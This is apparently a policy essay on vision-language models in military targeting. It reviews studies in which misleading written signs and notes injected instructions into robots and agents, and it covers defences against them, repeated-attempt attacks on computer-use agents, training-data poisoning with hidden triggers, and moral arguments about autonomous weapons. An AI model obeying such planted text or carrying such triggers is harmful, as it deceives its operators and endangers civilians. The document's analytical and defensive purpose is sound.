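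The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with the similarly dated Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that were presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the command stated the full sorting rule. Gemini's rate was 41.2% with the rule and 21.3% with a simple command that named only the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. If they are right, a more detailed target profile might not make a model harder to mislead, though a fruit-sorting experiment is weak evidence about targeting.

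In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the paper note. This is encouraging for supervisors, because anyone who read the reasoning before the robot acted could see that the plan came from the note.

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, and write that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note. Their other figures contradict this. Their percentages imply that GPT-4o complied in about 77% of the trials in which it mentioned the note, Gemini in 58% and Qwen in 21%. So Qwen mentioned the notes less often, and it also complied less often when it did mention them.

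### Newer and larger models

Larger models are not necessarily harder to mislead. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used smart glasses to take more than 200 photographs of misleading signs and tested 12 models on them. The large open model Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time in three tasks, including giving directions and judging whether the way ahead was safe. The much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 0% to 19% of the time in the same tasks. Among the newer commercial models, the signs misled Gemini 3 Flash about directions 54% of the time but never about safety, while they misled Claude Haiku 4.5 about safety 23% of the time but never about directions. Each of these rates seems to come from only about 26 photographs, so the differences between tasks may partly be due to chance.

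Developers have made clearer progress against text injected through software, such as hidden instructions on a web page. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results are relevant to decision-support systems whose language models read reports, since an enemy could plant false documents. They are weaker evidence about how a model responds to signs it sees through a camera.

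A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, but attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% after eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Still, an army with many trucks can make many attempts and print more copies of any sign that works.

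### The cost of ignoring text

Samarakoon and colleagues also measured three defences. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the same model, in a separate query, to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
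| Masking all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking did no harm in this test because the fruit could be sorted without reading. On a battlefield, the same software would cover "PRESS" on a vest, "AMBULANCE" on a van and the name over a school gate. It would probably leave a red cross visible, because that is a symbol. Military vehicles have written markings too, but fighters rarely label their pickups as military, so masking would probably remove more evidence for sparing people than for attacking them.

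Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, studied the trade-off between resisting misleading signs and following useful ones. A sign reading "TURN RIGHT" may steer a car around a roadblock or off a cliff. Six existing defences protected models from misleading signs largely by making them ignore useful ones. GPT-5 behaved similarly with no defence. In one comparison it followed none of the misleading messages but only 3.7% of the helpful ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a security test that used only misleading signs.

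In Chang and colleagues' own defence, one model lists the text in the scene, another judges whether to follow it, and a third makes the plan. With this setup, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful messages and still none of the misleading ones. This result gives some support to the separability premise, at least between models. But the helpful and misleading test messages differed in content, with copyright warnings on one side and requests for indecent edits on the other. "AMBULANCE" is the same word on a real ambulance and on a truck full of ammunition, so a model can't tell the two vehicles apart from the word alone.

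A milder defence has a similar problem with labels. Li and colleagues had a language model score each piece of text for how much it resembled a malicious instruction, then blurred only the high-scoring text. This reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's failure rate in the three worst tasks from 100% to between 12% and 15%. The method would probably leave "AMBULANCE" readable, which would protect falsely labelled vehicles as well as real ambulances.

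Lu and colleagues make two versions of the picture, replacing any text that might affect the answer with irrelevant words. They adopt a new answer only if both versions produce it. This corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by attacks and made only 0.5% to 1.1% of the right answers wrong. They expect right answers that depend on genuine text to be kept, because without that text the two versions will often produce different answers. Different answers are less likely when a question has only two possible answers. Asked whether a vehicle is military, a model might answer yes for both edited pictures of a real ambulance, and the defence would then adopt the mistake.

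A hospital's list of its vehicles, or a record of where the van had been that morning, would be better evidence than anything in the picture. Without such evidence, armed forces could treat written markings only as a reason not to strike, though this would reward anyone who used false markings.

### From test scenes to the battlefield

None of these experiments attacked a fielded military system. They used commercial or open models in ordinary settings such as streets, rooftops, stairs and a laboratory table, and they did not measure how often an attack would succeed against a military camera at operational distances.

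A real attack could be harder than one in a laboratory. Painted words may not show up on a thermal camera and won't be readable in most radar images. An officer watching the same video might notice a strange sign, and armed forces may have unpublished defences. But a military adversary would have more time and money than a university laboratory. Some military systems also use the same commercial or open models that researchers have already attacked, and small models on drones may lack the protections that developers build into their largest ones.

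### Attacks through the supply chain

An adversary can also interfere with a model well before it is used. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial foundation models add ways to attack any military system that uses them. Developers train these models on huge collections of web pages, and an adversary can publish material that ends up in them. This poisoned data could make a model behave normally until a particular trigger causes it to fail. The people who write or rate training answers could also introduce faults, deliberately or by accident.

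Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a product and where it came from. Nobody can provide this for a commercial model trained on much of the web. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore conclude that militaries may need to insulate their AI from commercial foundation models. In 2024 they cited the US Navy's chief information officer, who had advised against using such models in operations. Two years later, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran.

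If an armed force uses an open model, its enemy can download the same weights (the model's parameters) and practise attacks on them. Even if the model is closed and commercial, the enemy may be able to buy access to a public version.

Khlaaf and colleagues write that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong. With full access to Qwen2.5-VL, they made almost invisible changes to images and got the result they wanted more than 94% of the time. Images altered for Qwen worked at most 14.2% of the time on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Attacks that use readable text can transfer better, since two of Samarakoon's 20 notes often worked on all three models.

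The argument from traceability is stronger because it doesn't depend on transfer. Testing reveals a hidden trigger only if the testers happen to try it, so an armed force that doesn't know what went into its model must accept some risk it can't measure. The evidence shows that adversaries could poison training data, but not that anyone has done so to a model used in targeting.

A model built only for military use would be easier to trace and harder for an enemy to practise on. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that it would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract information from its answers. Signs could also mislead it if it could read them.

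### One mistake in every copy

People are also deceived. Camouflage and decoys exist because they work on human observers, and the crew in Uruzgan made terrible mistakes without any enemy trying to mislead them. A model might well be fooled no more often than an analyst, but its mistakes would be distributed differently.

Suppose 100 drone teams each see a truck with the same false sign, and the sign has a 10% chance of fooling any one observer. On average it fools ten teams, whether they rely on people or on a model. If each team has its own analyst and their errors are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If all the teams use copies of one model that always responds in the same way, there is a 90% chance that the sign fools nobody and a 10% chance that it fools all 100. In general, the variance in the number of teams fooled is

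variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of teams, p is each observer's chance of being fooled, and ρ is the correlation between any two observers' errors. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 3 teams when ρ is 0 and 30 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 10.

Real people's judgments are not independent, because people share training and expectations. General McHale found that everyone involved in Uruzgan had made the same assumption about adult males. Copies of a model don't always respond identically, because distance, lighting and the model's random choice of words vary. But an adversary with a copy of the model can try a thousand signs in private and use the one that works most often, so it doesn't have to accept a 10% chance of success. It can't practise on the other side's analysts in this way.

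Sharing one model also has an advantage, because developers can send a fix to every copy far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of analysts. But somebody first has to notice the deception, and copies that all make the same mistake provide none of the warning that comes when analysts disagree about a truck.

Using models from different developers would restore some of this disagreement. One of Samarakoon's notes worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands and never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen. However, different models can also share a weakness. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) found one shared by six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

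In one experiment, each of 300 images contained two overlapping texts, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both texts correctly in 96% of the images. The models usually read the outlined text, but none read the shaded text in more than 1% of the images, even when the prompt explained where to look. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text almost perfectly. The experiment used one style of lettering and tested reading, not decisions. Still, if an officer had asked three of these models to check one another on the full-size images, all three would nearly always have missed the shaded words, which a person would usually have read.

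## Does better contextual reasoning answer the moral case for human judgment?

If a vision-language model could read the scene on the farm road as well as a competent soldier, it would tell rifles from rakes and notice when a man was surrendering as reliably as the soldier does. No public test shows that any model can do this, but assuming one could helps identify which moral objections depend on machines being bad at reading context.

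Philosophers made most of these objections before vision-language models existed. They had in mind weapons that choose targets without anyone approving each strike, but some of their arguments also apply to an officer who approves whatever a model outputs.

### Reducing judgment to rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. They offered two in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). John Danaher sets out the one about rules in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), roughly as follows:

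1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Line 2 has a long philosophical tradition behind it. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment involves general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often accept that applying them takes judgment. Recognizing surrender takes judgment, for example, because any list of gestures that count as surrendering would leave some out.

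Purves and colleagues spent much less time on line 1. They thought it fairly obvious that a computer follows instructions someone has given it, and they cited Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use. They had narrow weapon systems in mind, which they described as unable to diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass for human in conversation.

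Learned models show that "codifiable" has two meanings, and the conclusion doesn't follow under either. A VLM runs on instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and no programmer wrote down what surrender looks like. If "codifiable" means that someone can state the principles, McDowell may well be right, but a machine no longer needs anyone to state them. If it means that some calculation can produce the right judgments, line 1 is true, but McDowell's argument about moral codes gives little support to line 2.

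Danaher made much the same objection in 2015, pointing out that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Purves and colleagues had answered a related criticism by saying that their claims, if true, would hold for every future AI. That is a fair reply to the charge that their argument depends on current technology, but it doesn't help if line 1 is false.

### What models know about ethics

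Weakening an argument that machines can't judge doesn't show that they judge well. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are among the optimists. They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics in which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. MoReBench's creators had asked models to analyse each dilemma and marked the answers against the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the rubrics.

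| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the philosophers' points in its list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about the final column. LLaMA 3.1 8B is a small, old model whose analyses were much worse than the others', yet its lists covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini's did. Listing relevant considerations seems easy for almost any model trained on enough text. The drone crew in Uruzgan could presumably have listed them too. The failure there was that people gave too little weight to the considerations that the video contained.

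Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. After they had 44% of the criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score for the models' analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. But AI models helped loosen the criteria used to grade other AI models, since GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most tests use scenarios in which the morally relevant features are already highlighted. For example, if a model is given the description "a soldier with his hands raised has dropped his rifle", it doesn't have to work out which details matter. The researchers propose also testing whether models can pick out the relevant features themselves and recognise when they need more information. When they buried those features among irrelevant details, several models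 did significantly worse than people.

Zhu and Lazar also cite findings that vision-language models still performed far worse than people on a test of social norms in first-person video, and that irrelevant emotional details shifted language models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They limit their own claim to structured dilemmas. The capacity premise may therefore still be true of current models, but establishing it now requires evidence from tests rather than a general argument about rules.

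### Imitation

A model that passed every such test might still only be imitating moral judgment. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. It distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons.

Some evidence of the problem comes from *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which gave moral dilemmas to 13 language models and graded their justifications on a six-stage scale of moral development. Unlike people, all 13 mostly reasoned at the two highest stages. But some used these high-stage justifications for choices that belonged to much lower stages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of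 them consistently.

The complaint about imitation can mean two things, and better contextual reasoning answers only one. Suppose a model recommends sparing men who wave white cloths because men who do so in its training text are usually spared. If it has no grasp of why surrender matters, it may fail when someone surrenders in a way nobody has written about. This worry about reliability is the main practical reason for testing competence. According to UAB, one co-author's university, Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A model that handled unfamiliar cases as well as a soldier would largely remove this worry.

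The other meaning is that even a machine that imitates human judgment perfectly doesn't understand what it is doing, and that it is wrong in itself for something without that understanding to decide whether to kill someone. Performance tests can't resolve this objection.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. This could show whether a model has stable commitments, but not whether stable commitments are enough.

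Little philosophical work seems to apply these ideas to targeting. Drinkall comes closest, and warns that the debate about autonomous weapons may distract from language models that are already entering strategic decisions. However, Drinkall's simulations measure which targets the models choose, and don't address whether a model could choose for moral reasons.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other objection would apply even if a weapon chose a lawful target every time, because it concerns why the weapon chose that target. The just war tradition has required right intention since Augustine, and Purves and colleagues apply this requirement to individual acts of killing as well as to the decision to go to war.

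In one thought experiment, a racist soldier wants to kill members of a particular race but obeys every rule. He shoots only people he may lawfully shoot, yet most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight. A sociopathic soldier, who can't be moved by moral reasons, is a closer match for a machine. An army might enlist a few such people by mistake, but it shouldn't deploy thousands of them as a policy.

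On the accounts of reasons that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss, acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act, and they deny that AI has such attitudes. A VLM makes this denial less obvious than it was in 2015, because it can write that a man should be spared since he is surrendering, and editing his raised hands out of the picture may change its answer. But a smoke alarm also responds to smoke without having a reason to sound. Whether a VLM has anything more than this is a question about minds, and a model could read every scene as well as a soldier does without settling it.

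One reply is that the weapon doesn't need reasons of its own. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban partly on the grounds that such machines get their goals from people. If so, the intentions that matter are those of whoever sends the weapon.

Danaher presents a harder challenge, using invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes. A machine that can't act for moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, choosing the soldier means 150 more attacks on the wrong target, which is a terrible amount of harm to accept for the sake of good motives.

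Purves and colleagues largely accept this. They claim to have found a reason against autonomous weapons that always counts but can be outweighed, and say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh it. They also accept the awkward consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that can pick out soldiers but not to one that kills whoever steps on it, although they regard the discriminating landmine as a moral improvement. The argument from right reasons can't support an unconditional rule that a person must judge if even its defenders would let results override it.

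Officers can act for moral reasons, so having one approve each strike seems to satisfy the objection, provided the officer thinks about the target. A soldier who fires because a trusted scout has identified an enemy position can be acting for a good reason, and so can an officer who relies on a model. But an officer who automatically approves every recommendation in a queue isn't acting for the reasons that were supposed to make human decisions valuable.

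### Who answers for the dead?

Better contextual reasoning does not answer Robert Sparrow's argument, because the weapon in his main example already understands the situation correctly. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by an AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, even though it knows they want to surrender. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. This would be a war crime if a person had done it, so Sparrow asks whom we could justly hold responsible.

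The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't choose where to land. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame whoever launched it. Sparrow thinks we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it. Punishment requires suffering that we could take seriously, and docking a robot's wages or restricting its movements wouldn't necessarily cause any.

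He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but aren't fully responsible for what they do. In both cases, either nobody is responsible for a wrongful death or an officer is blamed for something outside his control.

This matters to Sparrow because he thinks responsibility is the least we owe an enemy. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

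One objection is that nothing can be between a tool and an agent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea that a weapon could genuinely decide to kill yet bear no responsibility for the decision. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), says that autonomous weapons don't decide anything. They carry out targeting rules people gave them, so the people who chose the kinds of target made the decision to kill. He also thinks critics greatly overstate the gaps in accountability, since criminal responsibility works much the same for attacks by autonomous weapons as for attacks by soldiers. If he is right, a VLM's mistake is like a stray shell, and even Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for stray shells.

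But Heller's description fits older software better than it fits VLMs. His example is a rule to fire when a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95%. When an officer types "insurgents preparing an ambush" into a VLM, nobody has given the model a rule for what an ambush looks like. The officer picks the words but has little control over what the model matches to them, and so may be in something like the position of a commander of child soldiers, even if the VLM has no goals of its own.

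Sparrow also saw in 2007 that keeping a person in charge wouldn't remove the problem. He described fighter pilots whose displays use AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether we could blame a pilot who shot down the wrong aircraft because the display had mislabeled it.

Improving the model can make it harder to assign blame for a mistaken killing. A court martial can find an officer reckless for trusting a model that is wrong a third of the time, but trusting one that has been right 999 times out of 1,000 is reasonable. If the next man it identifies as a target turns out to be a farmer, there may be nobody to blame. This can also happen when an officer reasonably relies on a human analyst, but investigators can ask the analyst what he saw and punish him if he was careless.

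There are two main ways to fill the gap. A senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, which would be less unfair because the officer would have volunteered. The relatives would then have someone to hold responsible, but perhaps still no explanation of why this particular man died. The second, more surprising way is to punish the machine, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends. It argues that robots able to tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, and that it would be useful to build them to respond appropriately when people blame them. This might improve the robots, but Sparrow wanted punishment that a grieving family could recognise as punishment, and the family probably wouldn't see a correction to a robot's behaviour that way.

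### Dignity

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) bases his case for a ban on a duty not to give machines the authority to start using lethal force. He also argues that the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgment. If he is right, a machine that always reached the correct verdict would still not satisfy the law, because no human would have made the judgment.

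Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a passage that Heller quotes that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans", and that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes a shorter version of his argument, "Machines lack morality and mortality". Mortality is relevant because a soldier who knows that he too will die has some idea of what he is taking from the person he kills.

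A related complaint is that a machine reduces its target to a data point. Contextual reasoning makes some difference here. A weapon that matches heat signatures treats everyone with the same signature alike, while a VLM might detect that one man is limping, has put down his rifle and is holding a child's hand. A model that used these details would be treating him as an individual, at least in the sense that his circumstances would affect the outcome. It still wouldn't understand the value of a life, which was Heyns's concern.

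Heller's best reply is that existing weapons are open to the same complaints. A bomb dropped from 25,000 feet kills people the crew can't see. In barrage fire, soldiers fill an area with shells or bullets without aiming at anyone in particular. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Victims of a missile usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose them, and Heller thinks some might prefer a machine that is more likely to kill them instantly.

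Some of Heller's examples are weaker than his argument needs. A submarine hunted in wartime is usually military by nature, and even the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack such objects in places without civilians. He also mentions signature strikes, in which US drones killed unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, but many people objected to those. Someone who believes in the dignity argument can accept that some existing practices are wrong for the same reason. That makes the argument more demanding than its supporters usually admit, but it doesn't refute it.

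In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins tried to find an objection that would apply only to machines. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in relation to other human beings. A commander can't pass that permission on to a robot, so using one disrespects the enemy soldiers. This objection applies however well a machine reasons about context, and it explains why a rifle differs from an autonomous weapon. But it depends on an unspoken agreement whose terms nobody has settled and which conscripts never chose to make.

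Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but advises critics not to rely on dignity alone, because she finds the concept ambiguous and accepts that other weapons also compromise it. Another reason for caution is that, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) reports, some of Heyns's strongest language about dignity concerned unmanned weapons in law enforcement. A police officer may normally kill only to stop a serious threat, so the conduct of the particular person matters greatly. In war, soldiers may attack a uniformed enemy while he sleeps, and it is less clear that each such killing now involves the fresh decision Heyns wanted.

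### The soldier in the comparison

The case for letting machines judge starts from the flaws in human judgment. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that machines could comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. In Schieman's summary of the book, machines wouldn't be angry, frightened or frustrated, would have better sensors, and would escape some of the biases that distort human thinking. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that Arkin's standard is modest, since a machine needs only to do better than the average soldier, not to be morally perfect.

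Heyns acknowledged in his 2013 report to the United Nations that a machine can also take risks that a soldier can't be expected to take. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to stay alive, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it.

Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" was meant to ensure that a robot obeyed the law, using constraints that people had written in advance, so the objection about rules applied to it. Learned models avoid that objection, but nobody can read a VLM's criteria for a lawful target the way engineers could read a governor's constraints and argue about them.

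The models also lack one of the advantages that Arkin expected. They have no fear of dying, but they sometimes describe what their training makes likely rather than what the picture shows. One of the studies that Zhu and Lazar cite found that language models showed stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions. Being out of danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such errors anyway, since the Predator crew watching the vehicles in Uruzgan were safe in Nevada.

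Heller objects that opponents of these weapons seem to imagine a person who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps negative emotions under control. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. He also thinks critics exaggerate how often a soldier needs to read intentions. In a war between states, anyone wearing the enemy's uniform is normally a lawful target, and recognising a uniform is a form of object recognition. As evidence that machines are good at this, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Recognising uniforms through smoke from a moving drone is much harder.

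Heller wrote in 2023 that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He designed his argument to work without machine common sense, so a model that did understand context would extend his case from men in uniform to men in ordinary clothes, which would strengthen it. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, so he also thinks the law would require them to use an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer civilians.

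Arkin's critics can reply that machines should be compared with a military institution rather than one frightened soldier. Armed forces have screeners, lawyers and commanders partly because individuals are unreliable. In Uruzgan, a military lawyer at Kandahar reached the right conclusion from the same video that had misled others. An institution that listened to him would be a more demanding standard than Arkin's average soldier, and a fairer one when the decision takes hours. Arkin's standard seems about right for decisions that someone must make in two seconds under fire.

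### Counting civilians

Arkin and Heller both want results to decide whether a human or a model makes the judgment. If a model would kill fewer civilians than a human decision-maker, keeping the human would mean that some civilians died so that someone capable of moral judgment could make the decision.

The risk to civilians from refusing a safer weapon is easy to overlook because the two sides often have different victims in mind. Those who argue from dignity are often concerned with soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill, and want a person to make the decision to kill them, while those who argue from outcomes are concerned with civilians, whom nobody should be killing at all. If an army refuses a safer weapon for the soldiers' sake, civilians bear the extra risk, which seems hard to justify to them unless the difference is very small.

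Many critics recognize the strength of this argument. In *Robots and Respect*, a later article, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have typically allowed, at least in restricted settings, but defends the intuition that something is still wrong with it. Others, such as the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, would oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot. Heller concludes that nobody can rebut such a view, because people either accept its premises or they don't.

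The best reply to the argument from outcomes uses its own terms. Heyns pointed out in his report to the United Nations that autonomous weapons might reduce the casualties in each war and still increase the total, because governments would find it easier to use force. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection of all, although he notes that it applies to most weapons developed in the past century. The same thing can happen within a single war:

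attacks on the wrong target = number of attacks × share that are wrong

A lower error rate alone doesn't show that civilians are safer, because the army may also attack more often. With Danaher's hypothetical error rates, people would hit 20 wrong targets in 100 attacks. A machine with a quarter of that error rate, 5%, would hit 50 if it let the army make 1,000 attacks. To hit no more wrong targets than people did, it would need an error rate of 2%. CSIS credits Maven with roughly a tenfold increase in attacks on the first day of the Iran war. However, more attacks early on could shorten a war, so the total number of mistakes might fall in the end.

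For now, the choice between principle and outcomes is hypothetical, since no public test has compared a VLM with trained analysts.

### Which arguments need machines to be bad at context?

| Argument | Premise it rests on | If a model read context as well as a competent soldier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral judgment can't be reduced to rules | Capacity | It would fail |
| Models only imitate moral reasoning | Both | The worry about unfamiliar cases would mostly go, but the worry about understanding would remain |
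| A killer must act for the right reasons | Principled | It would stand, though its authors let results outweigh it |
| Someone must answer for each death | Principled | It would stand, and blaming the user could become harder |
| A machine reduces people to data points | Both | It would be weaker |
| A person must decide each killing | Principled | It would stand |
| Outcomes for civilians should decide | Rejects the principled premise | It would favour machines more, unless armies attacked more often |

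"Principled" in this table means independent of how well a machine reads a scene, though other features of the machine may still matter. A machine that could suffer and feel remorse might satisfy Sparrow, and one with real moral beliefs might act for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues think no AI could ever have such beliefs, and making machines better at describing pictures won't settle whether they are right.

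Advocates rarely keep these arguments apart. In a 2015 passage quoted by Danaher, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots declared that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". It explained this principle mostly in terms of capacity, saying that robots would lack human judgment and the ability to understand context, and would therefore fail to meet the laws of war. Heyns did something similar in his 2013 report. He listed robots' difficulties with surrender, wounds and intentions, but also said that armies might be obliged to use robots if robots ever complied with the law better than people.

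Combining the arguments makes sense for a campaign, since an audience needs to accept only one of them, but it becomes a problem as models improve. Campaigners who object mainly because machines would kill more civilians may eventually have to change sides, while those who object because someone must answer for each death can drop the claim about context without weakening their objection.

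## How else could work be divided between models and people?

Armed forces could divide the work by what a model's output is allowed to cause, instead of giving perception to machines and judgment to people. A model that misidentifies a truck does much less harm if its output can only delay a strike than if its output can start one.

### Describe, challenge, halt or nominate

An armed force could let a model challenge a strike or halt it. A challenged strike still goes ahead unless someone responds, whereas a halted strike waits until someone lifts the halt.

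| What the model may do | The error that does the harm | Who could catch it | Who answers for a wrongful strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe a scene | It writes "rifles" when the objects are pipes | Anyone who looks at the image, or has another source | The officer who attacked on the description |
| Challenge a decision | It misses a mistaken strike | Staff, if they still do their own checks | The officer, who had already decided |
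| Halt a strike | It misses a mistaken strike, or holds up one that would have saved lives | Staff for the misses, and whoever can lift a halt for the false alarms | The officer who ordered the strike, or whoever lifted a correct halt |
| Nominate or select targets | It puts a civilian on the list | The officer who approves the target, or nobody if the weapon attacks by itself | The officer in law, though blame is hard to assign if the model is usually right |

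Critics worry least about models that only describe a scene. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, accepts tools that only present information, because officers can still weigh the circumstances themselves, but she objects to tools that generate targets. However, in Uruzgan the description "military-aged male" did much to mark people as targets. An armed force could ban words like "fighter" and "flanking" from a model's output, but the model could still misidentify a pipe as a rifle.

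When a model is used to challenge an officer's decision, the officer thinks about the target first, which is the order Sharkey recommends. The deference to machines seen in the experiments on overreliance then spares people if the model can only give reasons against striking, but it would lead to attacks if the model could also give reasons against holding fire. Maven's new warnings about doubtful intelligence are close to this use of a model.

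### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to help people choose targets, but not to power weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In 2026 this restriction led to a public dispute with the Pentagon.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

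In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment that trained troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His case against these weapons is a version of the capacity premise, so it would weaken as models improved.

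The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use what it buys, within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, so the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would understandably object to that. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei denied wanting such control, writing in *Where things stand with the Department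 of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

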